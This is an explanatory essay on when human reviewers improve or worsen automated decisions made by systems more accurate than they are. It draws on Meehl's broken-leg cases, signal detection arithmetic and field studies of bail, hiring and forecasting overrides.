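# Spotting anomalies when the system is better than its human reviewers

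## When the system is better than its reviewer

In human review of automated decisions, software makes or proposes a decision and a person checks it. Hospitals use this kind of review for scans and banks use it for loan applications, and the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk uses. The reviewer can question the system's output or override it by substituting their own decision. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI* as people deliberately monitoring a system and intervening when needed, with the aim of making harm rarer and less severe.

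Having a reviewer re-judge every case is easy to justify while the reviewer is the better judge, but on ordinary cases the system often is. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes the resulting irony that people end up supervising software meant to overcome their own imperfections. One proposal is that reviewers instead look only for anomalies, meaning signs that give reason to doubt the system in a particular case.

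To see why anyone would want a reviewer to do less, take a doctor who reviews software that reads chest X-rays and labels each one "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". Say that on ordinary images the software is right 90% of the time and the doctor 80%, and that their mistakes are independent, so the doctor does no better or worse on the images that the software gets wrong. Out of 1,000 images they then divide like this:

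| | Software right | Software wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right | 720 | 80 |
| Doctor wrong | 180 | 20 |

The doctor and the software disagree on 260 images. If the doctor reads every image herself and always keeps her own answer, she corrects 80 of the software's mistakes and overturns 180 of its right answers. Accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, which is what she would achieve without the software. If she accepts the software's answer in half of the disagreements, chosen at random, she corrects 40 mistakes and overturns 90 right answers, and accuracy is 85%. These results don't depend much on the assumption that the doctor and the software make errors independently. They may both get the same difficult images wrong, which would change both the 80 and the 180, but the difference would still be 100 because the software gets 900 images right and the doctor gets 800. The doctor helps only if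 she can pick out the disagreements in which she is right, and how sure she has to be also depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Real reviewers have some insight, though not a lot. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets in which people made decisions with an AI's advice, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting deepfakes. The datasets contain more than 41,000 judgements by 1,229 people. The AI was right 77% of the time. In 21% of all cases the AI was right and the person initially disagreed, and people then took its advice only 34% of the time. In another 13% the AI was wrong and the person's own answer was right, and people kept their answer 80% of the time. Per 1,000 cases, people therefore overrode about 139 of the AI's right answers and corrected 104 of its wrong ones. Accepting every output unread would have given about 35 more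 right answers.

### How common the situation is

Psychologists were comparing human predictions with those of formulas long before AI, in a debate that Paul Meehl opened in 1954. The best-known summary is *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that William Grove and colleagues published in 2000. It covered 136 studies of health and human behaviour in which human judges and a mechanical procedure, such as a formula or a statistical table, had predicted the same outcomes. The mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the method of analysis, the procedure was substantially better in 33 to 47% of the studies and the human judges in 6 to 16%, with the rest close to ties. The pattern also held for more experienced judges. These results suggest that the formula is usually, but not always, at least as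 good as the human judge.

The evidence from medicine is more mixed. Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination*, reviewed 41 studies that compared clinicians with models at predicting patients' outcomes. Of 124 comparisons of discrimination, which is the ability to rank patients who will have the outcome above those who will not, 46.7% showed no significant difference, 25% favoured the models and 28.2% favoured the clinicians. The models were better calibrated, meaning that their stated probabilities more closely matched how often the outcomes occurred, but only four studies compared calibration. They rated 39 of the 41 studies as being at high risk of bias, so this is weak evidence in either direction. Similarly, in a more recent study, *Assessing Risk of Early ICU Admission or Death at Emergency Department Triage*,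 the scores that hospitals already use to spot deteriorating patients did not clearly outperform the judgement of emergency staff.

Those are mostly simple scores, which differ from language models. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. Those with access to a language model had a median score of 76% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 74% for those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points above the unaided group, so the doctors gained very little from a tool that outscored them. Written cases are tidier than real patients, but Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) covers a study of real emergency-department records, in which an AI model diagnosed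 better than two experienced physicians using only the information they had at the time. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reports a system more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

All of this concerns whether the person or the AI is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examine how the two perform together in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. They fixed their plan of analysis in advance, searched through 5,126 papers and kept those that reported how well the person did alone, how well the AI did alone, and how well the two did together. That left 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 effect sizes. The measure is Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation, where 0.2 conventionally counts as small and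 0.5 as medium.

People with AI did a good deal better than people without it (*g* = 0.64), but on average they did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, was better alone (*g* = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07). The result depended on which was better, and that matters more than the average. The combination beat both when the person was the better judge (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so this very nearly measures what the doctor does in the table above.

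One of the 106 experiments shows the split especially clearly because it kept the interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy the same and varied only the task. The AI was right 73% of the time on both tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI. In classifying photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves over the AI. The experiments did not test this hypothesis, and Berger and colleagues did not find support for it when they sorted the people in five of their datasets by skill. High and low performers showed no systematic difference in how they handled the AI's advice. Designers often display the AI's confidence or reasons to help people judge when to trust it, but these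 displays made no significant difference to the combined result.

In *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated their earlier meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, screen them and extract the data. The October 2026 run covers 420 papers and 1,955 effect sizes, nearly all from studies that the first meta-analysis did not include. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) and again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). The second figure rests on only 171 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, and shrinks to −0.20 without eight outliers. The researchers also checked their agents on only 30 papers per stage. Even so, the second figure is negative, as it was in the first meta-analysis. Fewer than one effect size in ten came with a measurement of the AI alone, so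 most published comparisons cannot show whether the person added anything to the machine. An organisation cannot tell either if it has never measured its reviewers, its system and the two together on the same cases.

The data from medicine are still too limited to rely on. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten eligible studies. In those that also tested the model alone, clinicians using the model did not always beat it, but the pooled estimate of diagnostic accuracy comes from two studies and is compatible with almost any result.

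This partly supports giving reviewers a narrower job. The 2024 meta-analysis contains just three experiments in which people and AI had separate sub-tasks from the start, and their average result was positive (*g* = 0.22) but far from significant. The 2026 update associates a division of labour with better combined performance, but in an exploratory analysis that cannot establish cause. Such experiments are also limited in what they can reveal about anomalies. In one of the datasets that Berger and colleagues reanalysed, the original researchers took 1,600 reviews of 20 Chicago hotels, trained the AI on 80% of them and tested people on the rest. Every test case was therefore of a kind already in the AI's training data. That is a reasonable way to measure accuracy, but it cannot show how well reviewers notice strange cases.

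### What counts as an anomaly

A system's training distribution is the population of cases its training examples come from, with its mix of common and rare ones. For the chest X-ray software, it might be adult patients at three hospitals, X-rayed on those hospitals' machines in the years when the developers collected the images. A routine case is of a kind that the developers built and tested the system on, and on which it is more accurate than the reviewer. An anomaly is anything that gives reason to doubt the system, and there are three kinds.

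An *unfamiliar input*, or out-of-distribution input, is a case unlike the training data. If someone uploads an X-ray of a knee, the input is far out of distribution, and any person would notice the difference at once. The software may not detect it, because a classifier with two labels assigns one of them to every input, so the knee may come back as "no pneumonia". A chest X-ray of a four-year-old is near out of distribution if all the training images were of adults. The difference is subtle, so both the image and the software's answer will look plausible. "Near" and "far" are two ends of a scale with no agreed boundary, and they are relative to the training data, so a child's X-ray is routine for software trained on children's X-rays.

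*An implausible output* is one that conflicts with something else the reviewer knows or can find out. For example, the software might report that both lungs are clear when the patient's notes record that a surgeon removed the left one last year. This can happen even when the image is ordinary, because systems also make mistakes on familiar inputs.

*A change in circumstances* affects the whole stream of cases rather than a single one. When it lasts, statisticians speak of distribution shift, and it comes in two forms. Write *x* for the input and *y* for the right answer. The probability of meeting a given pair is

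p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

where p(x) describes which inputs turn up and p(y | x) describes which answers are right for a given input. Either factor can move. If the hospital buys a new X-ray machine that produces sharper images, p(x) changes: the inputs look different, while pneumonia is still pneumonia. This is covariate shift. Now suppose that the software also names the likeliest cause of each pneumonia, and a new virus arrives that leaves the same shadows on the lung as an older infection. The images look as they always did, but the right answer for them is now a different one. That is a change in p(y | x), or concept shift, and it is the nastier of the two for a reviewer, because the inputs alone may give no hint of it.

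These kinds of anomaly overlap. An unfamiliar input, such as a child's X-ray, may produce an absurd output, and a new children's ward will make that rare input a daily one. The kinds are still worth separating because people in different positions are needed to spot them. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting the report on one patient, from systemic oversight, where someone watches results over many cases and decides whether the system needs retraining. Real-time oversight can catch an unfamiliar input or an implausible output, but usually not a slow shift, because no single case looks wrong.

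The software can also be right about an anomalous case. It may read the four-year-old's lungs correctly. A reviewer who stops that case has found a real anomaly, but if she then overrides a correct reading, she makes the result worse.

### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Signal detection theory is psychologists' standard way to describe how well people find rare faults among many sound cases. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose applying it to the people who oversee AI. They present a conceptual argument, not an experiment, that oversight reduces risk only if the overseer reliably detects errors. They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, provided someone first settles which standard of fairness applies.

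The theory starts from two proportions. The hit rate is the share of real anomalies or errors that the reviewer flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound cases that the reviewer flags. Neither means much without the other, since a reviewer who flags everything has a hit rate of 100%. Together they separate two things that a plain accuracy score mixes up. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell faulty cases from sound ones. Response bias is how readily the reviewer raises a flag, given the same amount of evidence. The usual measure of sensitivity is

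d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a distance, in standard deviations, along a bell curve. Someone who flags at random has a d′ of 0, and someone who catches 84% of faults while flagging 16% of sound cases has a d′ of about 2. The distinction matters for anyone who manages reviewers. Telling them to be more suspicious shifts their bias, which raises hits and false alarms together. Sensitivity improves only if they get better information or more skill.

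Berger and colleagues count a "hit" when a person follows correct advice, so their published rates are defined in the opposite direction from the ones here. If we count overrides as flags, and assume as they do that people who agree with the AI leave its answer alone, their reviewers caught 104 of the 230 wrong outputs in every 1,000 cases and overrode 139 of the 770 right ones. That is a hit rate of 45%, a false-alarm rate of 18% and a d′ of about 0.8. The reviewers could tell right outputs from wrong ones to some degree, but not well enough to be worth having on those tasks.

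The share of overrides that are right depends on the base rate, which is how common real anomalies or errors are among all cases. In these datasets the AI was wrong 23% of the time, and about 43% of the overrides were right. If the same reviewers checked a system that was wrong 2% of the time, and caught errors and overturned sound outputs at the same rates, then in 1,000 cases they would catch 9 of the 20 errors and overturn 177 of the 980 sound outputs. Only about one override in twenty would be right. Reviewers who knew how good the system was would presumably override it less often, so the real figure might be somewhat better, but they would also catch fewer than 9 of the 20 errors unless something had made them better at telling errors from sound outputs.

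## The case for leaving exceptions to people

Reviewers often miss a system's errors, but some errors are obvious to anyone who knows one extra fact. The standard example comes from Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, in which a formula predicts whether people will go to the cinema on a given night. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) retells it with a Professor X, whose occupation, age and habits give him a probability of 0.84 of going on Friday. The researcher then learns that the professor broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast, and nobody would keep the 0.84 estimate after learning that.

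Psychologists have called this kind of exception a broken-leg case ever since. Broken legs are so rare that the people who built the formula had no reason to include them. Grove and Meehl argue that such rare facts still matter, because a wrong guess matters to the patient concerned, and because many different rare facts may together affect a sizable group of people.

In his 1957 paper *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?*, Meehl answered that we should use our heads when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. The paper also discusses "stop items", facts that override everything else in the formula. An ordinary variable such as age only raises or lowers the prediction, and other variables can outweigh it. For the chest X-ray software, a stop item might be a note in the file that the image shows a knee.

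Rarity explains why the formula misses the broken leg, but two other features justify the override. Anyone can see a hip cast, so the fact is almost certain. Its effect is almost certain too, since everyone knows that people in hip casts stay at home, whatever their training or favourite theory. Grove and Meehl point out that experts who override a formula usually have neither kind of certainty. For example, a parole officer might think that a prisoner has had a change of heart and so won't reoffend. If she is right about the change of heart 70% of the time, and a real one keeps people out of trouble 70% of the time, both steps of her reasoning hold in only about half of cases.

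Without a fact of this kind, a good formula is very hard to beat. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, explains why with a short piece of decision theory. Write *x* for everything the formula knows about a person, *y* for the outcome (1 if the person goes to the cinema, 0 if not) and *p* for the prediction. Suppose that each prediction costs (p − y)² and that the aim is to keep the average cost low. The formula has to give the same *p* to everyone with the same *x*. If a share *q* of those people go to the cinema, their average cost is

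q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²,

which is lowest when p = q. The best prediction is therefore the rate at which similar people went in the past, as long as the future resembles the past. Once both sides agree to compare averages, a person who works from the same *x* can at best match that rate. But the broken leg isn't part of *x*, so the result leaves room for a reviewer who knows something that the formula doesn't.

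On average, a reviewer has little room to improve on the formula. Take 1,000 professors whom the formula treats alike, 840 of whom go to the cinema. If it predicts "goes" for all of them, it is right 84% of the time. Suppose five of the 160 who don't go have broken legs. A reviewer who overrides just those five predictions raises accuracy to 84.5%. Now suppose she also overrides the predictions for 25 more professors because they look tired or have essays to mark, although they go as often as everyone else. She loses about 21 correct predictions and gains about four, so accuracy falls to 82.8%.

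### Too many broken legs

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl thought experts behave much like this reviewer. In a 1989 article in *Science*, they objected that experts see far too many broken-leg exceptions, and so make more wrong corrections than right ones.

*Statistical Prediction Versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) describes two experiments in which people given a simple rule did worse than the rule alone. In 1968, Goldberg gave experts a rule for telling neurosis from psychosis in the results of a personality test. The rule was right about 70% of the time, and the experts who had it were right less often. In 1986, Arkes, Dawes and Christensen asked people which baseball players had won an annual award and told them, truthfully, that the player on the higher-placed team had won 70% of the time. Always following this rule would have given 14 correct answers. People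 who knew a lot about baseball and people who knew little both averaged fewer than 14, and the experts did worse than the others, apparently because they used the rule less. Some of the experts may have remembered who won, which would be an excellent reason to override the rule. Dawes and colleagues acknowledge that researchers had tried this in only a few settings.

They also tell a story about the University of Oregon's psychology department, which wanted to reject weak applicants automatically by their grades and test scores. Dawes told the admissions committee that it would see only applicants who had passed this screen. He then secretly added some who had failed it but seemed to have a particular strength that the scores didn't reflect. None of his colleagues noticed, or rated any of these applicants highly enough to give them a chance of admission. The strengths that made them look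 like exceptions were fairly common among all the applicants, and for each of them there was another applicant above the cut-off with a comparable strength. The story shows only what the committee thought, not how the rejected applicants would have done as students.

Grove and Meehl generalize the objection with some arithmetic. An expert and a formula are equally accurate on the yes-or-no predictions where they agree, so an expert who was right in most of their disagreements would be more accurate overall. Experts were seldom more accurate in the large meta-analysis that Grove led, and Grove and Meehl conclude that overrides tend to be wrong.

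Grove and Meehl then answer their own objection. Experts sometimes disagree with a formula because they have spotted something special, but they also give ordinary facts the wrong weight and are inconsistent from one case to the next. A few good overrides could be hidden among many careless ones, in which case the fault lies in undisciplined overriding, not in the idea that exceptions exist. Telling experts to ignore broken legs might make them less accurate, because they would lose their good overrides and still weigh everything else badly. Grove and Meehl suggest that experts should accept that the formula is generally better and set a high threshold for overriding it. In 1996 they knew of no study that had tested whether this works.

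Meehl described the test in 1954. When a clinician says that a patient is different, someone should record it and later count how often the clinician was right in those cases. Field data on overrides now make such counts possible.

### What the argument needs

Anomaly-only review turns Meehl's occasional exception into a regular job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes people *in* the loop, who approve each decision, from people *on* the loop, who monitor the system and step in on exceptions, and people *over* the loop, who set its objectives and review its performance as a whole. The proposal moves reviewers from the first position to the second. It makes sense only if four things are true:

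1. The system's failures gather in recognisable cases.
2. People can recognise those cases.
3. Once they do, people have something better to offer than the system's output.
4. Software cannot do the recognising as well.

Errors don't have to cluster in unusual cases. Dawes and colleagues note that much of how people's lives turn out depends on luck after the prediction, such as which old friends a parolee happens to meet in the first few days out of prison. An error caused by such luck looks just like a correct prediction at the time. Or suppose the X-ray software makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 images, 90 of them on ordinary adult chests. A reviewer who corrected every mistake on the unusual images would still leave 90. To refute the premise for a particular system, someone would have to sort its known errors and find them about as common in ordinary cases as in unusual ones. Even if errors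 are more common in unusual cases, there may be too few such cases for a reviewer to make much difference.

The case for leaving exceptions to people also assumes that people can recognise the failures. A hip cast is easy to see, but the X-ray of a four-year-old may look unremarkable to a reviewer with 200 more images to check that morning. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) summarises comments by Ben Green, a professor at the school, that overseers often have many cases to review and a tight schedule. Researchers can test the assumption by mixing known anomalies into a reviewer's normal work. It fails if the reviewer flags the anomalies hardly more often than the sound cases.

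A reviewer who spots an anomaly must also be able to do something useful about it. A radiologist who has only treated adults may realise that the software can't read a child's X-ray, but she may not be able to either. Recht makes a similar point about cases completely unlike past experience, which neither the expert nor the formula can handle. The radiologist could still send the image to a children's radiologist instead of settling the case herself. The premise fails if reviewers get no better results on the anomalies they find than the system does.

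The evidence on this is mixed. Extra information seems to be necessary for a good override, but it clearly isn't enough. Dawes and colleagues cite a hospital study in which a critical-care doctor who had examined the patients predicted their outcomes better than APACHE-II, a score for how ill intensive-care patients are. The doctor had information that the score lacked. Interviewers for the Pennsylvania parole board also had extra information, because they met the prisoners. But in a one-year follow-up of the parolees, none of the interviewers' ratings had a correlation above 0.06 with whether parole succeeded, while a formula using three facts from the prisoners' records had a correlation of 0.22, which is itself weak. The interviewers were somewhat better at predicting how serious any new crimes would be (0.27), but a record of whether the person had used heroin predicted this better (0.45).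 *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, likewise notes that people who know things an algorithm doesn't still often misjudge when to override it.

The premise about software is the one most likely to become false. In 1954 Meehl credited clinicians with an ability to notice the unusual that statistical techniques lacked "at present". Some of that ability came from access to information, which later systems can also be given. APACHE-III, the successor to the score that did worse than the doctor, predicted survival in intensive care better than doctors did. Recht observes that language models can now process the detailed electronic records that hospitals keep, so fewer facts are available only to people. If a detector catches as many anomalies as the reviewers do, with no more false alarms, then the premise is false for that task and people no longer need to look for anomalies,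 though they might still be the best choice to decide those cases.

### Other views of what reviewers are for

Some specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, would remove the reviewer wherever the system is clearly better. They worry that the more reliable a system is, the harder its supervisor finds it to keep paying attention and the less prepared she is when it fails, which they call the control problem. Experts are as prone to this as novices, and training doesn't help much. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people have an impossible task when they must check a computer brought in to improve on their judgement. These specialists would instead divide the work into parts and leave each part entirely to the person or the system, whichever does it better.

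New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation, a public insurer, planned a system of this kind in 2018. It handled about two million injury claims a year and accepted about 96% of them. The software would accept simple claims immediately and pass the rest to staff. It could not decline a claim, so claimants would never lose a payment because of the software alone, and nobody would have to watch it. But nobody would see the claims it wrongly accepted. An insurer can probably afford some of those, whereas a hospital that accepted software's "no pneumonia" results without review would send some sick people home.

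Removing the reviewer also assumes the system will stay as good as it was when someone last measured it. Recht warns that statistical predictions become less accurate as the population changes, and that medical risk scores may go unrevised for decades although they become ineffective within years. Even if no one checks individual cases, someone still needs to monitor the results over time.

Dawes and colleagues would instead build known exceptions into the system. If clinicians believe that a fact matters, the designers should add it to the model and use the data to test whether it does. The fact can even be a subjective impression, such as how much an interviewer liked the candidate. They cite a 1972 study by Einhorn in which pathologists examined biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. The pathologists rated nine features of each biopsy and also rated overall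 severity. Their overall ratings were almost useless for predicting how long the patients would live, but a formula that combined the nine feature ratings had modest success. The pathologists had evidently seen something useful but combined it badly. This is a good argument for having people supply the observations and the model weigh them.

It works less well for things that almost never happen. Designers can't learn from data how much a broken leg matters if the data contain no broken legs, and Grove and Meehl point out that just ten yes-or-no facts divide people into 1,024 groups, many of which will be nearly empty. Stop items partly solve this problem, because designers can add them from common knowledge without any data. But designers have to think of them first, and a reviewer who keeps running into exceptions is well placed to suggest them. Anomaly-only review therefore fits quite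 well with this approach, with people handling each new kind of exception until the software can.

A different view is that people should keep some decisions however accurate the system becomes. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, argue that oversight shouldn't depend on how alert someone is. They propose "Non-Delegable Junctures", steps in a process where human judgement is part of what it means to do them properly. Their example is qualitative content analysis, a research method in which people sort passages of text into categories. Researchers must decide which concepts are relevant, accept or reject each category, and discuss the finished categories with colleagues or with the people they studied. One AI agent may suggest categories and another may apply them, but the second can't start until people have approved the categories and their approval has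 been recorded.

This position doesn't depend on people being more accurate than AI, so better AI can't refute it. That also makes it hard to test, and Lehle and Kaesmayr present no evidence of how their design affects anyone's work. Their argument covers one research method, and anyone who wants to extend it to loans or X-rays would need to explain why those decisions belong to people. The software can ensure that someone has approved a step, but not that they thought about it. Recht defends discretion more generally, arguing that doctors and judges often consider benefits to the person in front of them that no average score includes.

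In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found two problems. First, people are mostly unable to provide the oversight that the policies expect. Their overrides usually make decisions worse, and judging someone else's prediction can be harder than making one. Second, the policies therefore give false reassurance, because agencies can adopt a faulty algorithm and avoid responsibility for the harm it does by pointing to the person who checks it. Green thinks agencies should fix or drop any algorithm that isn't good enough to use without a person correcting it.

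Green's alternative is institutional oversight. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case democratically and decide whether to approve it. An agency that asks its reviewers to look only for anomalies would still have to show that they can find them, and that they improve the outcome when they do.

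## Deciding when an override is worth making

We can calculate how good a reviewer has to be for her overrides to help. Let *e* be the share of the system's outputs that are wrong, *h* the reviewer's hit rate and *f* her false-alarm rate. Suppose for now that she overrides everything she flags. Let *q* be the chance that her replacement for a wrong output is right, *B* the benefit of correcting a wrong output and *C* the harm of replacing a right one with a wrong one.

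In *N* cases the system produces N·e wrong outputs. She overrides a share *h* of them and gets a share *q* of those right, so the total benefit is N·h·e·q·B. The system also produces N·(1 − e) right outputs. She overrides a share *f* of those, at a total cost of N·f·(1 − e)·C. The *N* cancels, so overriding pays when

h · e · q · B > f · (1 − e) · C.

Replacing one wrong answer with another counts as neither a gain nor a loss.

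Suppose software is right about whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia 98% of the time, and a doctor reviews its answers on 10,000 X-rays. She flags 60% of its errors and 5% of its right answers, and replaces every answer she flags. There are only two possible answers, so whenever the software is wrong her replacement is right, and *q* is 1. She fixes 120 of the 200 errors but spoils 490 of the 9,800 right answers, so accuracy falls from 98% to 94.3%. If a correction and a spoiled answer matter equally, she breaks even at 120 spoiled answers, a false-alarm rate of about 1.2%.

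The same doctor would be useful if the software were worse:

| Software's accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 600 | 450 | 91.5% | 6.7% |
| 95% | 300 | 475 | 93.3% | 3.2% |
| 98% | 120 | 490 | 94.3% | 1.2% |
| 99.5% | 30 | 498 | 94.8% | 0.3% |

A hospital that upgrades its software without changing its review process can therefore turn a helpful reviewer into a harmful one, even though she works as before. The table probably overstates her performance, since it holds her catch rate at 60% of errors, and better software may leave mostly those that are difficult to catch.

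When there are more than two possible answers, *q* falls below 1. If the software names one of five causes of pneumonia and the doctor picks the right replacement half the time (*q* = 0.5), she fixes 60 errors instead of 120 and still changes 490 right answers to wrong ones. Her break-even false-alarm rate is then 0.6%.

She could also do better by overriding less. In signal detection theory, a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 5% give a d′ of about 1.9. If her doubts follow the theory's bell curves, at her best threshold for the 98% software she would flag about 13.5% of the errors and 0.13% of the right answers. She would fix 27 answers and spoil 13. This agrees with Grove and Meehl's advice to set a high threshold, but 14 extra right answers are a small gain for the work of reading 10,000 X-rays.

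### Stakes and second looks

Even the doctor who spoils 490 answers to fix 120 does more good than harm if the benefit of fixing a wrong answer is more than about four times the harm of spoiling a correct one.

The stakes usually depend on the direction of the change. Say that missing a case of pneumonia is ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient for it. A doctor looking at one X-ray doesn't need to know her hit rate. She needs *p*, the probability that the software is wrong given everything she has seen, and she should override it if p·q·B is greater than (1 − p)·C, or

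p > C / (C + q·B).

She should change "no pneumonia" to "pneumonia" only if she thinks the software is at least 9% likely to be wrong, and make the opposite change only if she is at least 91% sure it is wrong. If the designers already took these stakes into account, the software will output "pneumonia" whenever there is much doubt, and she will rarely find a "no pneumonia" that is 9% likely to be wrong.

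Some errors are so obvious that a reviewer doesn't need the formula to decide whether to override them. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca) mentions pricing algorithms that offered a textbook for $23 million and thousands of products for £0.01 each. The penny prices cost some small sellers up to £100,000. A person who cancels a price like that is almost certainly right and saves a lot of money.

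In less obvious cases, the reviewer can ask for a second look instead of overriding the system herself. Suppose the doctor sends all 610 of her flagged X-rays to a specialist, who gets 95% of them right, regardless of whether the software did. The specialist corrects 114 of the software's 120 errors but changes about 25 of its 490 right answers to wrong ones. Accuracy rises to 98.9%, whereas overriding the software on the same flags lowered it considerably.

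The doctor's flags concentrate the software's errors. The software is right on 98% of all the X-rays but only 80% of the flagged ones, so the specialist only has to be right on more than 80% of those to do better. She still needs something the doctor lacked, such as more training or an earlier scan of the same patient. If she has the same information and habits as the doctor, she will tend to repeat the doctor's mistakes.

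A second look also takes time. Write *a* for the specialist's accuracy on flagged cases and *k* for the cost of each second look. Sending the flagged cases to her pays when

h·e·a·B > f·(1 − e)·(1 − a)·C + [h·e + f·(1 − e)]·k.

With equal stakes and the numbers above, a second look is worthwhile if *k* is less than about a seventh of the value of a correction. If each second look takes ten minutes, all 610 take about 100 hours, or a little over an hour for each extra right answer. That much time may be worth spending to correct a diagnosis but not the price of a T-shirt. In an emergency, *k* also includes any harm to the patient from the delay.

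### What happened to real overrides

In most jobs nobody knows *h* and *f*, but several studies have measured whether overrides helped overall. The most careful, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), covers 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again before trial, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of its release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

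These overrides are hard to score because nobody can observe whether detained defendants would have missed court if released. Angelova and colleagues used the fact that defendants get whichever judge is on shift, which makes the judges' caseloads comparable. They plotted each judge's release rate against the rate of misconduct among those released. Some judges release nearly everyone, so the researchers could extend the line to a release rate of 100% and estimate how all the defendants would have behaved. They repeated this for defendants below different risk scores, then compared each judge with the algorithm releasing the same share of people, lowest scores first. Because the release rates match, leniency alone doesn't affect the result, and a judge does better or worse than the algorithm only if she ranks defendants differently.

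Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and that 69% did worse than releasing the same number of people at random, though the second figure has a standard error of 14 points. About 16% of the people the judges released went on to misbehave, compared with an estimated 14.7% if the judges had released everyone.

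The judges were legally required to consider only misconduct, though they may have cared about other things too. The results were similar when the researchers weighted each offence by its cost to society. The algorithm was only a simple points score, and 10% of the judges did better than it. An estimated 95% did worse than a more sophisticated algorithm. Good overriding is therefore possible, but it was rare in this city.

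Hiring managers also did poorly when they overrode a test. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 companies that adopted an online test for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated applicants green, yellow or red, from best to worst, but managers could still hire whomever they liked. Turnover was a serious problem at these companies (half of the workers who left did so within about three months), so the researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. They counted an "exception" whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant went unhired. Across 445 managers and 91,000 hires, managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. A smaller dataset on output per hour gave no sign that these hires made up for it by working faster.

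This evidence is weaker than the bail study's. Managers weren't randomly assigned to make exceptions, and the data don't include job offers, so a manager whose green applicants all turned her down would look as if she had overruled the test. The results also don't show that the companies would have been better off without the test. According to NBER's research summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*, introducing the test raised the average length of employment by about 15% even though managers kept their discretion.

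Demand planning is more encouraging. Planners at manufacturers and retailers routinely adjust software's forecasts of how much of each product customers will buy. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies and found that adjustments improved accuracy on average in three of them. Large changes tended to help more than small ones, which often did harm, and upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones. The researchers' working paper, Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues' *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), gives the average error before and after the planners' changes, as a percentage of actual sales:

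| Change | Software's error | Error after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, downward | 46.9% | 26.6% |
| Manufacturers, upward | 29.1% | 39.6% |
| Retailer, downward | 40.9% | 28.5% |
| Retailer, upward | 32.1% | 64.9% |

At the manufacturers, upward changes slightly reduced the median error, and much of the harm came from a few very bad changes. At the retailer, planners seem to have confused how much they expected to sell with how much they wanted in stock. But the planners also had a system that was easier to beat than the judges did, because the retailer's software was less accurate than assuming that next week's sales would equal this week's.

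Kesavan and Kushwaha's *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (2020) reports an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but increased it for products whose sales were still growing and reduced it for mature and declining ones.

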